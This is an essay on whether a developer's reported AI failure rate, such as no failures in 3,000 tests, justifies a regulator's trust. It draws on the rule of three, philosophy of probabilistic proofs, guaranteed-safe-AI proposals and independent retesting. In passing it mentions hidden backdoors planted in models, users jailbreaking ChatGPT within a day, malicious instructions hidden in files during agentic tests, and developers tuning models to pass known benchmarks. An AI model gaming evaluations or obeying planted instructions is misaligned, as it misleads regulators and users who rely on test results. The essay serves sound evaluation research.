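# Can a measured AI failure rate justify trust in someone who did not measure it?

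## What is handed over when a failure rate is reported

A failure rate is the probability that a system fails in a defined way on one use, or per hour or mile of use. Developers of AI systems estimate such rates by running the system many times and counting the failures, then report the result to a regulator, a customer or an insurer. The recipient, the party that the developer asks to rely on the result, has usually seen none of the tests. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) observes that one organisation routinely develops an AI system, another deploys it, and the people who rely on it can see little or nothing of how it produces its outputs. The recipient therefore needs to know when a developer's report gives good reason to believe that a system is safe enough, and what more is needed when it does not.

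A developer might tell a regulator that a model had no failures in 3,000 tests. Each test might be a single prompt, which the model fails if it gives a harmful answer.

### From no failures to a bound

A model can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass 3,000 tests without a failure about 74 per cent of the time, so a clean run of that length is only weak evidence against that rate. The probability falls to about 5 per cent for a model that fails once in 1,000 uses, and to about 0.25 per cent for one that fails once in 500.

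To get a bound, one looks for the rate at which a clean run would have a chance of exactly 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 3,000 the answer is 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the formula gives a result close to 3/n for any sizeable n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact version for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event under study, and they warn against inferring from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that never appeared during a drug's development. The same arithmetic applies to machines. Ladkin and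 Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, say that a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 requires 3,000 failure-free demands at 95 per cent confidence, and 4,600 at 99 per cent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the 95 per cent figure at about 2,995 for tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models.

The 1 in 1,000 is a 95 per cent upper confidence bound, which means it was computed from test results by a method that gives a value below the true failure rate in at most 5 per cent of repetitions. The 95 per cent describes the method, not the chance that this model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, although Ladkin and Littlewood explain it in roughly that way, as a better than 19-in-20 chance. That chance also depends on how likely the various rates were before testing, which the tests do not settle.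 If the regulator thought beforehand that the rate was either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, each equally likely, then by the likelihood formula that Kaur uses, 3,000 clean tests would multiply the odds on the worse rate by 0.22. The regulator should still give the worse rate a probability of about 18 per cent.

### What the regulator has to accept

The mathematics is sound, but it applies only if the developer ran the kind of experiment it assumes. In a discussion of automated driving, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) traces failed evaluations to a common cause: the measurement process does not preserve the assumptions that connect the observation to the claim. The claim based on the 3,000 tests depends on five such assumptions.

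1. The system in the tests is the system that people will use.
2. The developer drew the test inputs independently from a stated distribution.
3. Whoever scored the tests recognised every failure and counted it correctly.
4. The developer reported all the results.
5. The test distribution resembles the operational profile, that is, the distribution of inputs and conditions the system meets in real use.

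The regulator can't tell from the report which version of the model the developer tested, how varied the prompts were, or how well the scorer recognized harmful answers. A developer could truthfully write "no failures in 3,000 tests" after testing last month's version, trying 3,000 rewordings of a few prompts, or using a scorer who missed the harmful answers.

The identity of the system, one of the five items, is harder to establish for an AI product than it might be for a bridge or a valve, because AI products change under the same name and testers often reach them by a different route from the public. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) points out that evaluators commonly study a single access layer that end users generally do not use. An organisation that relies on such a test cannot know whether the product its users get applies its safety mechanisms in the same way.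 *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) asks evaluators to record the model version, the date of access, the sampling settings and any tools attached to the model, partly to guard against silent updates. The regulator can check such a record, but until someone does, it is another unverified statement by the developer.

Independence matters more than its place in the derivation suggests, because it alone permits the step from 1 − p to (1 − p)^n. Test authors tend to write prompts in families, from a modest number of templates, and a model that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 tests provide about as much evidence as 880 independent ones, and the bound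 loosens from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 300. Kaur says the correction is only approximate, but positive correlation always makes a run without failures more likely.

The bound also applies only if the 3,000 inputs are a sample from a wider population. If they are a fixed list, the developer already knows the exact result on it and needs no bound. NIST's *New Report* separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions, and asks evaluators to make clear which they mean.

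Daniels and Tudor argued in 2022 that it is a flawed model to treat software as a Bernoulli process, which is a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure each time. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that their examples do not meet the conditions for using the model. Ladkin thereby defends the mathematics but also concedes how much depends on the conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood had already given an example in which runs are not independent, as the formula requires. Part of the working memory of the Linux operating system keeps its contents when the machine restarts, so one run can leave traces in the next.

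Ladkin and Littlewood require the scorer to detect every failure. Missed failures quickly raise the bound on the failure rate. If the scorer overlooked a single failure among the 3,000 tests, the correct bound is about 1 in 630. If the scorer tends to miss half of all failures, it is 1 in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harms when a trial found none.

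Even a careful scorer has to decide whether one test is a prompt or a single answer to it. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a small open model the same prompts repeatedly. The model failed about 5.5 per cent of the time even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, so passing once on a prompt does not establish that the model will pass on it again. Kaur found the resulting ambiguity in the published documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four prompts, but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad. Users receive individual answers, but nobody outside the company can work out the failure rate per answer from what Anthropic published.

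The hardest assumption for a recipient to check is that the reporting is complete, because a report need not show any sign of the runs it omits. *The Evaluation Differential* asks evaluators to list excluded cases for this reason. Current practice falls short of that. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading AI models, Kaur found only one result that came with exact counts of both failures and tests. The developer who reported no failures in 3,000 tests gave both counts, which is more than most of those disclosures did.

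Even if the regulator accepts everything so far, the bound holds only for inputs like those in the tests. Kaur shows that, without some assumption linking the test distribution to the distribution in use, a test run without failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Suppose one real request in 100 is of a kind that the tests left out, and the model fails on every such request. Its failure rate in use is then at least 1 in 100, ten times the bound, even though the testing was done correctly. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Years of good records will contain no instance of that combination, and a new customer whose equipment happens to send it will see failures that nobody could have predicted from the records. They conclude that the two distributions must be identical, a condition that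 hardly any AI developer could claim to meet. The form of the question matters too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test.

One response, proposed in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), is for regulators to require developers to publish the assumptions behind a safety evaluation, justify each one, and have outside experts review them. Barnett and Thiergart hold that without this justification, it is not appropriate to infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. Their list concerns dangerous capabilities and differs from the five assumptions above, but the same principle applies.

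### Between parties and between settings

The five assumptions involve two kinds of transfer, one between parties (from the tester to the recipient) and one between settings (from test to use). If the regulator had watched the developer's whole test run, it would know how the developer drew the inputs, how the scorer marked the answers, and that no results had gone missing. Those assumptions concern transfer between parties. But neither the regulator nor the developer would know whether the test inputs resembled real use, which is an assumption about transfer between settings.

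The identity of the system involves both kinds of gap, the one between the parties and the one between the test and the use. The developer knows which version it tested, and the regulator has to be told. But a customer may later connect the model to other software, or an update may alter it, and then the system in use is no longer the one that was tested. Scoring doesn't fit neatly into one kind either, since a developer can be honestly wrong about how many failures its scorer caught and pass the error on. The distinction still matters because a remedy for one kind of gap may do nothing for the other, as when an honest developer has tested the wrong things.

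In philosophy, warrant is what gives a person good reason to believe a claim. It differs from truth because, as Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) remark in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a correct prediction can rest on inadequate grounds, and an unlikely outcome can follow a well-grounded forecast. Testimony is a report that someone relies on for a claim they have not checked themselves. The developer and the regulator may both correctly believe the 1 in 1,000 failure rate, but on different grounds. The developer's warrant consists of prompts, answers and scoring records, while the regulator has the developer's testimony that these exist and gave the stated result.

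### What the recipient wants to know

The 3,000 tests bear most directly on the claim that the failure rate is below a certain figure. Regulators usually want to know whether the system is safe enough, which no amount of testing can settle without a decision about how much failure to tolerate. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) treat this as a decision for a public authority to make before the tests and separately from them, and compare it with setting a speed limit. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests and answers a million a day will fail about a thousand times daily. That may be tolerable for clumsy translations but not for wrong doses of medicine. For flight control, Levy and Perl cite a ceiling of one failure in a billion hours. Supporting that figure in the same way would take about three billion hours without a failure.

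A patient or a driver may instead want to know that the system will not fail this time, which no failure rate above zero can guarantee. Someone who began by regarding every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely would, after 3,000 tests without a failure, put the chance of failure on the next one at 1 in 3,002. That chance is small, but it is an average over inputs of the tested kind, and the person asking may not be average. Mukundan and colleagues point out that an applicant assessed by a hiring system can resemble the people in the data on every recorded feature and still differ from them in something nobody recorded. They allow that evidence about a population can inform a forecast about one person, provided somebody justifies the comparison.

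### Five views

There are five main views of what the developer's report can do for the regulator. The first is that statistical evidence cannot be handed over as a proof can, because it is not what the philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls transferable: its content alone does not convince a competent reader. The second is that the regulator should repeat the test or send an independent tester. The third takes a more generous view of testimony and holds that a report from a reliable source is enough. The fourth, which comes from cryptography, is that trust in the tester should be replaced with mathematical checks that the regulator can carry out. The fifth, held by many safety engineers, is that test statistics can only be one part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

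## The view that statistical evidence cannot be handed over as a proof can

The idea of transferability comes from an argument about prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Computer scientists have a fast test that leaves whoever runs it almost certain that a large number is prime, but mathematicians refuse to count the result as a proof. Everyone accepts the statistics, but they disagree about whether evidence that rightly convinces one person can do the same for another.

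### A test for prime numbers

The obvious way to find out whether a number n is prime is to try dividing it by every number up to its square root. If n has hundreds of digits, no computer could finish the job. The Miller-Rabin test looks instead for a witness, a number below n with a property that it could not have if n were prime. For an odd n the test runs like this:

1. Subtract 1 from n and keep halving until the result is odd. Call the odd number d and the number of halvings s.
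2. Pick a number b at random from 1 to n − 1.
3. Raise b to the power d, divide by n, and keep the remainder.
4. Square the remainder, divide by n and keep the new remainder. Do this s − 1 times in all.
5. The number n passes the check if the first remainder is 1 or if any of the remainders is n − 1. Otherwise b is a witness, and n is composite, which means not prime.

A prime always passes, because of a theorem of Fermat's and because 1 has only two square roots among the remainders on division by a prime. A composite number occasionally passes too. For example, 221 is composite because it is 13 × 17. Halving 220 twice gives 55, so d is 55 and s is 2. With b = 137 the remainders are 188 and 205, so 137 is a witness that 221 is composite. With b = 174 the remainders are 47 and 220, so 221 wrongly passes.

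Gary Miller found the property in 1976. In 1980 Michael Rabin proved that at least three-quarters of the numbers below any odd composite n are witnesses. A composite number therefore passes one random check with probability at most 1/4, and k independent checks with probability at most 1/4^k. With 15 checks, the probability is less than one in a billion.

As with the 3,000 tests, what one should conclude also depends on what one thought beforehand. Bayes' theorem gives

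P(composite | k passes) ≤ (1/4^k) × P(composite)/P(prime).

After 15 passes, someone who initially thought the odds were 1,000 to 1 against n being prime should put the chance that it is composite below one in a million. A few more passes would satisfy almost any doubter.

### Fallis's challenge

For encryption, mathematicians are happy to use numbers that have passed such a test, but they will not add one to the list of largest known primes without a deductive proof, whose steps, if correct, guarantee the conclusion. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, quotes David Harel's joke that probabilistic methods are good enough for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival", and asks what mathematicians gain by requiring such a proof.

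Fallis has a good reply to the natural view that certainty is what separates a proof from statistical evidence. Trial division gives a deductive proof that a number is prime if it is carried out correctly, but a large number requires an enormous number of calculations, any of which can go wrong. The Rabin test requires far fewer. It can also err by chance, but the tester can make that risk as small as she likes. The overall chance of wrongly declaring a number prime can therefore be lower with the Rabin test than with trial division.

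The history of published proofs supports his case. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the error in Kempe's proof that four colours suffice for any map. Two groups of topologists once claimed contradictory results, and careful examination found no mistake in either proof. Proofs also leave out steps. Gödel only sketched one step in his proof of the second incompleteness theorem, and nobody published the full argument until decades later.

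Fallis considers other aims that might explain mathematicians' refusal. He argues that wanting to be able to find mistakes later does not explain it, because anyone who doubts a Rabin test can run more checks. Nor does wanting to understand why a result is true, because mathematicians accept trial division, which doesn't explain why a number is prime either. Some aims would explain the refusal, such as a wish never to be wrong through bad luck alone, but Fallis cannot see why anyone should care so much about that kind of error if avoiding it means being wrong more often. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he was inclined to say that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, ought to publish results confirmed probabilistically. Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* defends the refusal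 on different grounds, based on our reluctance to say that someone knows a lottery ticket will lose.

### Easwaran's answer

Fallis had asked what an individual mathematician wants from a proof. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, grants nearly everything Fallis says about this and asks what a community of mathematicians needs. He starts from Rabin himself, who said at a meeting in 2005 that probabilistic proofs are "non-transferable" but did not clearly explain what he meant. On Easwaran's account, a proof is transferable if an expert in the field can become convinced of the conclusion by considering the steps alone, regardless of how the author found them.

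Suppose an author publishes four checks on the composite number 221, with b equal to 21, 47, 174 and 200. It passes all four, and any reader can confirm this by redoing the arithmetic. Only six of the 220 numbers below 221 fail to be witnesses, so an author who drew b at random would get four passes in a row about once in 1.8 million attempts. But an author who went looking for numbers that pass could find these four in a moment. The author knows how the numbers were chosen, but a reader can't tell from the calculations, which are correct and look the same either way.

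The reader could find the factors of 221, but she may be unable to factor a number with several hundred digits. Easwaran points out that even a composite number will often have a hundred non-witnesses for an author to list. The list alone is therefore poor evidence that n is prime. It becomes good evidence if the author picked the numbers independently of n, but the reader has only the author's testimony that this happened.

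A long deductive proof does not have this defect. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of certain algebraic structures, runs to around 10,000 pages, and no single person has followed all of it. But a specialist who doubts a page can read it and judge the reasoning for herself. Gaps are acceptable for the same reason, provided experts can fill them in. Easwaran regards proofs that depend on a computer as borderline, and he counts this in his theory's favour because journals were hesitant about them too.

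The blog post *Deductive proofs* (2012) connects this with the origins of proof in debate, where one's opponent is by definition not to be trusted. Its example is Edward Nelson's announcement of a proof that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict themselves. Terence Tao soon found a flaw in the argument without needing to know whether Nelson was honest or how he had worked, and Nelson withdrew it.

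Easwaran thinks that taking the choice of checks away from the author would not, in general, repair a probabilistic proof, even if everyone agreed to use successive digits of π or a published table of distances between stars. The author may still be able to choose a number that passes the agreed checks. Suppose a theorem requires only that some member of a large set be prime. An author who knows the checks in advance can search the set for a composite number that passes them all and present it as the prime. If mathematicians had settled on 21, 47, 174 and 200 as their standard checks, for example, 221 would pass all four despite being composite.

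Easwaran concludes that the values have to be new each time, from a source such as the nanoseconds between the author's keystrokes. The reader must then again take the author's word for the values, unless someone else draws them after the author has committed to a number, as in some cryptographic schemes. Readers can also run their own checks, and Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, considers that enough to make an argument transferable.

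### How much the norm is worth

Easwaran describes which arguments mathematicians accept for publication, but leaves open whether they ought to insist on transferability. He thinks transferability improves a body of knowledge in a minor way, because all the evidence is open to inspection, and that mathematicians might come to know a great deal more if they gave it up. He also accepts that they learn much of their mathematics from one another's testimony. In a comment under *Deductive proofs*, he explains that transferability only ensures that no accepted result has to depend on testimony.

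Experimental scientists do without transferability. A reader of an experimental paper relies on the authors' word that they carried out the experiment as described and got the results they report. Scientists instead ask for a description of the method full enough for others to reproduce the result. Easwaran thinks probabilistic proofs do just as well by this standard. A regulator who reads a failure rate is in much the same position as the reader of an experimental paper, so mathematicians' refusal to accept probabilistic proofs is not by itself a reason for the regulator to reject the rate.

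When Fallis returned to the subject in 2011, he now agreed that understanding how mathematicians choose their methods requires looking at their community's goals, but he denied that the goals transferability serves can explain a complete rejection of probabilistic proofs. He seems to be right that the explanation is incomplete. The value of open inspection is a reason to prefer a deductive proof where one exists, but it is much less obviously a reason to reject strong probabilistic evidence when nobody has anything better.

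D'Alessandro argued in 2023 that accepted proofs are often not transferable either. Some contain serious errors that experts can repair with existing methods, though not at a glance. His strongest example is Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Several groups found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in the papers and fixed them with Perelman's own techniques, and mathematicians credit him with the proof. A reader could not have been convinced by the steps alone, since some were wrong. Referees don't usually try to find every such error. When Line Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians about refereeing, they described checking the surprising parts line by line and judging the rest by whether it seemed reasonable.

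D'Alessandro concludes that a proof must be right in outline and open to repair, a condition he calls corrigibility. But he keeps one part of Easwaran's requirement, that a competent reader must be able to check any step she chooses. Random checks fail this part even when the author is honest, because nobody can tell from a list of numbers that they were drawn at random. The objection therefore removes only a demand for perfection, which no regulator would make anyway, and the reader must still rely on the author's testimony.

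### From prime numbers to AI tests

None of these philosophers was writing about AI, but their example is fairly close to the 3,000 tests. The model corresponds to the number n, the prompts to the random checks, and a harmful answer to a witness. Suppose the developer publishes all 3,000 prompts and answers. The regulator can read the answers and agree that none is harmful, much as a reader can redo the calculations for 221. But the published material does not show whether the developer drew the prompts at random or kept the ones the model was already known to handle.

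An author can also pick the number to suit the checks. Similarly, a developer might test several versions of a model and submit one that had no failures. If 14 versions each had a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and each faced its own 3,000 random tests, the chance that at least one would pass them all is about even. A public benchmark, like the agreed list of digits from π, stops the developer from choosing the questions, but a developer who knows them in advance can keep adjusting the model until it passes.

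Failures are much easier to hand over than clean records. Anyone who does the arithmetic can confirm from a witness that n is composite, even if the person who found the witness was lucky, biased or looking for trouble. Similarly, anyone who can run the same model can use a prompt that produces a harmful answer to confirm that the model is capable of failing. The regulator doesn't need to ask how many other prompts the finder tried before that one, but does need to ask this about a record of no failures.

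The comparison fails because Rabin's theorem has no counterpart for AI models. The theorem guarantees that at least three-quarters of the possible checks will expose any given odd composite number, so the chance that such a number would pass three checks is below 2 per cent. No similar limit covers every unsafe model, because a model can be unsafe and still fail on so few prompts that it would usually pass 3,000 tests.

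The mathematical case also has no counterpart to real use. The tester draws from the numbers below n because the theorem is about those numbers, and a prime number stays prime. An AI developer draws from some set of prompts and hopes that users will send similar ones. Easwaran's argument concerns only transfer between parties, so it does not address whether users will do so.

### Handing over a proof

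If a clean test record cannot be transferred, a developer might try to supply something that can. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, ideally one with a proof that others can check. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

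Much of their argument is that a clean test record rules out little. People who attack a model to find its weaknesses may miss some serious ones. A malicious developer could plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The authors accept that a million safe miles in a self-driving car would suggest a failure rate below one in a million miles under the same conditions. But they add that human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once used to them, in which case the inference might no longer hold.

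The approach called guaranteed safe AI has three parts. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes, also mathematically, how the system's outputs would affect its surroundings. A verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, and in the strongest case produces a proof certificate that others can audit. For a drone, the specification might require that the aircraft never leave a safe region, and the world model would describe how it responds to its motors and the wind. Engineers who design automatic controllers already write such specifications routinely.

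Finding a proof can be very hard, but a fairly simple program can check a finished one step by step. A regulator who runs the checker doesn't need to know who found the proof or how many attempts failed before it. The developer with 14 versions may submit the only one that has a proof, and this selection does no harm, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on the other versions. A proof therefore doesn't require two of the five assumptions behind the 3,000-test claim, namely that the developer drew the sample properly and that there were no unreported runs that would undermine the result.

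Not every guarantee in this family has that advantage. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the programme, distinguishes several strengths. The strongest is a proof of a plain statement, such as that two subsystems will never operate at the same time. The next strongest is a proof that a probability is below some figure, such as that a component has at most a 1 per cent chance of overheating. A weaker kind shows only that an estimate will approach the right value as the computer runs for longer. A regulator could check the mathematics behind such an estimate and still not know whether this particular run had gone on long enough. The post concedes that one cannot trust any given estimate of this kind. For someone who did not run the computation, such an estimate has some of the drawbacks of an ordinary test report.

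Researchers disagree about whether anyone can produce the stronger kinds for large AI models. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that formal proofs are often hard to produce even for relatively simple programs, but they expect advances in automated theorem proving to help. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis and has spent years on the relation between testing and proof, is much more pessimistic in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks even a small model, with a few billion numerical parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the task, but he thinks it would also make the conclusions irrelevant.

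The proposal can partly avoid this problem. A verifier can sometimes check each output before anyone acts on it, instead of proving something about the whole model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this would work even if nobody understood the model. For example, a system that plans routes for a drone could be completely opaque, provided that every route came with a proof that it stays inside the safe region. This approach is less suited to conversation. They ask how one would specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, and observe that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world.

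### What the proof has to assume

The main objection to the programme applies even if every proof is valid. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," says Hatfield-Dodds. Someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world closely enough. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove each sequence harmless to humans. The logic might be flawless, but nobody knows enough biology to write the world model. He wants verification to be one method among several, but in most cases he would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why they think it won't.

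Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, urges extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the lander would reach the ground safely or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

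Proponents agree that their guarantees concern a model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least states them openly for others to examine. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing because they think it assumes less. The 3,000-test claim also assumes that the test prompts resemble those of real users, and the developer can leave that assumption out of its report.

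Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that AI systems could carry out complicated plans reliably only in a world that can be modelled accurately, so there would be less to fear from AI in a world too chaotic to model. This argument is less help to a regulator, because a model accurate enough for an AI to plan with may be one that no human can understand. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves suspect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in models of human behaviour.

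A more practical reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, a proof can rely on it without specifying the actual temperature. Engineers can also install a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a more cautious backup system when they diverge. The post also describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, which represented the soft rubber of the bat by three extra springs. The robot could beat most human players, but this example is less reassuring because, as the post acknowledges, nobody had certified how large the simulation's error might be.

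Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the system takes 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 90 per cent. To raise it to 99.9 per cent, ε has to be about 1 in a million. If engineers establish that figure by comparing predictions with observations, they need about three million independent comparisons without an error, by the rule of three. A regulator who did not make those comparisons is once again relying on a report of test results.

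The regulator would still be better placed than before. A developer's test record covers one version of one model, and the developer may be the only party able to produce it. A world model of how drones fly isn't tied to a particular AI system, so developers could reuse it for many systems. The regulator could also commission it from someone other than a developer and have it tested without access to any developer's product.

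## The view that the recipient should repeat the test or send an independent tester

A reader who suspects that an author chose checks the number would pass can test the number herself. Jackson thinks this resolves Easwaran's worry, because the author gives readers a recipe for the test. His example is a paper that states that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime and that readers can confirm this with the Miller-Rabin test, using as many checks as they find convincing. The reader draws her own random numbers, so it doesn't matter how the author chose his.

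A regulator could likewise treat the developer's 3,000 tests as instructions for an experiment, and either run it or send someone to run it.

### A recipe in place of a record

Jackson finds two requirements in Easwaran's definition of a transferable proof. Every competent reader must be able to rebuild the same argument the author had in mind, and must become convinced just by considering what the author wrote.

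Jackson argues that the first requirement would exclude ordinary mathematics. A paper might state without comment that 3/10 is less than 4/13. One reader might check this by cross-multiplying and comparing 39 with 40, and another by comparing the decimals 0.3 and 0.307. Neither knows which method the author used, and no editor would ask. The second requirement, he thinks, begs the question, because it forbids readers to run their own random trials when the dispute is about whether random trials can justify belief. Jackson regards the numbers an author drew as history, like a remark that she first proved a lemma in a different way, and thinks readers don't need to verify them.

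Easwaran anticipated the suggestion that readers could repeat the test. Two people who run the same deterministic program go through the same steps, so the first can pass a proof to the second, but if they draw random numbers, their steps differ and the second person gets new evidence instead of the first person's argument. Jackson's fractions don't fully answer this point, because both ways of comparing them start from what is on the page, whereas someone repeating a random test has to get something that isn't there. Easwaran's answer seems right as an account of what mathematicians mean by a proof.

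New evidence is more useful to a regulator than a copy of the developer's argument, because she knows how she got it. Suppose she draws 3,000 new prompts from the same stated distribution and the model passes them all. She then has an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty about its own runs. If she also believes the developer's report, she can pool the two sets of 3,000 tests and get a bound of 1 in 2,000.

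A failure in the regulator's run is harder to interpret. Even a model ten times better than the developer claimed would fail at least once in 3,000 tests about a quarter of the time, and one failure in 6,000 would still give a pooled bound of about 1 in 1,265. She can use the number of failures to judge whether two runs of equal length conflict. If both sampled the same model in the same way, each failure was equally likely to occur in either run, so the chance that all k failures would occur in hers is 1 in 2^k. That chance is 1 in 2 for one failure but 1 in 128 for seven, in which case she should suspect that the model, the prompts, the scoring or the reporting differed between the two runs.

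### What a rerun needs

Unlike Jackson's reader, who has the number in front of her, a regulator usually doesn't have the model. Unless the developer has published it, the model runs on the developer's computers, and the regulator needs permission or a legal power to use it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, list the other things a tester needs: computing power, test data, tools for running and scoring the tests, and the funding and agreements that keep all this available. They call an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can judge and publish without undue influence, can run and repeat the tests, and can keep doing so over time. A regulator with access for one month could repeat the 3,000 tests but could not check the next version.

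She also needs the settings. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two AI models hacking puzzles from two public collections. The common baseline was a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks in which a model reads and writes text), and tools for running commands and Python code. Each participant then changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit hardly helped. Higher temperatures lowered one model's success rate but left the other's about the same. Seah and colleagues suspect this was because two other settings restricted the second model to its more likely word choices. A tester who copied the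 temperature but overlooked those two settings might get a different rate from the same model.

Even with identical settings, a rerun will not reproduce every result. Of the 79 puzzles in the easier collection, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and the other model had mixed results on 39. A single attempt at each puzzle would therefore often produce a different list of successes. The rate varies less than the list, and after about five attempts, further attempts did little to reduce the uncertainty about it. A regulator should therefore compare rates, with their margins of error, rather than check whether the same prompts failed.

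The last requirement is a scoring rule. Another part of the same exercise tested whether models would commit fraud or leak private information. When a user asked for something harmful, the model passed only if it refused outright, and completing part of the task counted as a failure. Some harmless tasks came with a malicious instruction hidden in a file. A model that refused one of these tasks also failed, although it had done no damage. A second tester who counted every refusal as safe would get a lower failure rate from the same answers.

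### A certificate built for retesting

Levy and Perl want regulation to make retesting routine. Under their proposal, a public authority would set in advance the acceptable failure probability and the domain of inputs it covers, such as the variations in phrasing or sensor noise that a system will meet in use. The developer would then sample the system's behaviour within that domain, and the system would pass if an upper bound on its failure rate did not exceed the acceptable probability. Testing requires only sending inputs and reading outputs, so a regulator without access to the model's internals could repeat the procedure after every update. Levy and Perl say that a retest "either confirms or defeats the original certificate".

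For the measurements they use two existing tools, RoMA and its extension gRoMA. Levy developed both with colleagues. RoMA deals with one input at a time, for example a photograph that a car's braking system has correctly classified as showing a pedestrian:

1. Make many randomly altered copies of the photograph, none altered by more than the permitted amount.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
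3. Use the Anderson-Darling test, a standard check of fit, to see whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation and check again.
4. From the fitted curve, calculate the probability that a random alteration would push a wrong label's score past a set threshold.

gRoMA draws a random sample of inputs of one kind, such as pictures of pedestrians, applies RoMA to each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the observed average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).

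The bell curve lets RoMA estimate failure rates that are too small to observe. With 1,000 altered copies, the highest score will typically lie a little over three standard deviations above the average. A failure probability of one in a billion corresponds to six standard deviations. To estimate a rate that small, RoMA assumes that scores keep following the curve beyond the data, and a test on 1,000 scores can't check whether they do.

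The main evidence for the method comes from small networks, of about 300 neurons, that help aircraft avoid collisions. Another program, Exact Count, can calculate the true probabilities for networks this small by dividing up the whole space of inputs. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates differed from the true values by less than 1 per cent. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while Exact Count took hours and could not finish within a day on slightly larger networks. This is good evidence that RoMA can estimate ordinary failure rates quickly, but poor evidence about very rare failures, since an error of even a tenth of a percentage point is a million times larger than one in a billion, the limit Levy and Perl adopt for their braking example.

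### Is the bound definitive?

Levy and Perl overstate the result when they call it a "definitive" upper bound on the true failure rate. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the chance that gRoMA drew an unrepresentative set of photographs, but it assumes that the score for each photograph is correct. If the bell curve was the wrong shape, the score may be too low, and a margin for the choice of photographs does not correct that error.

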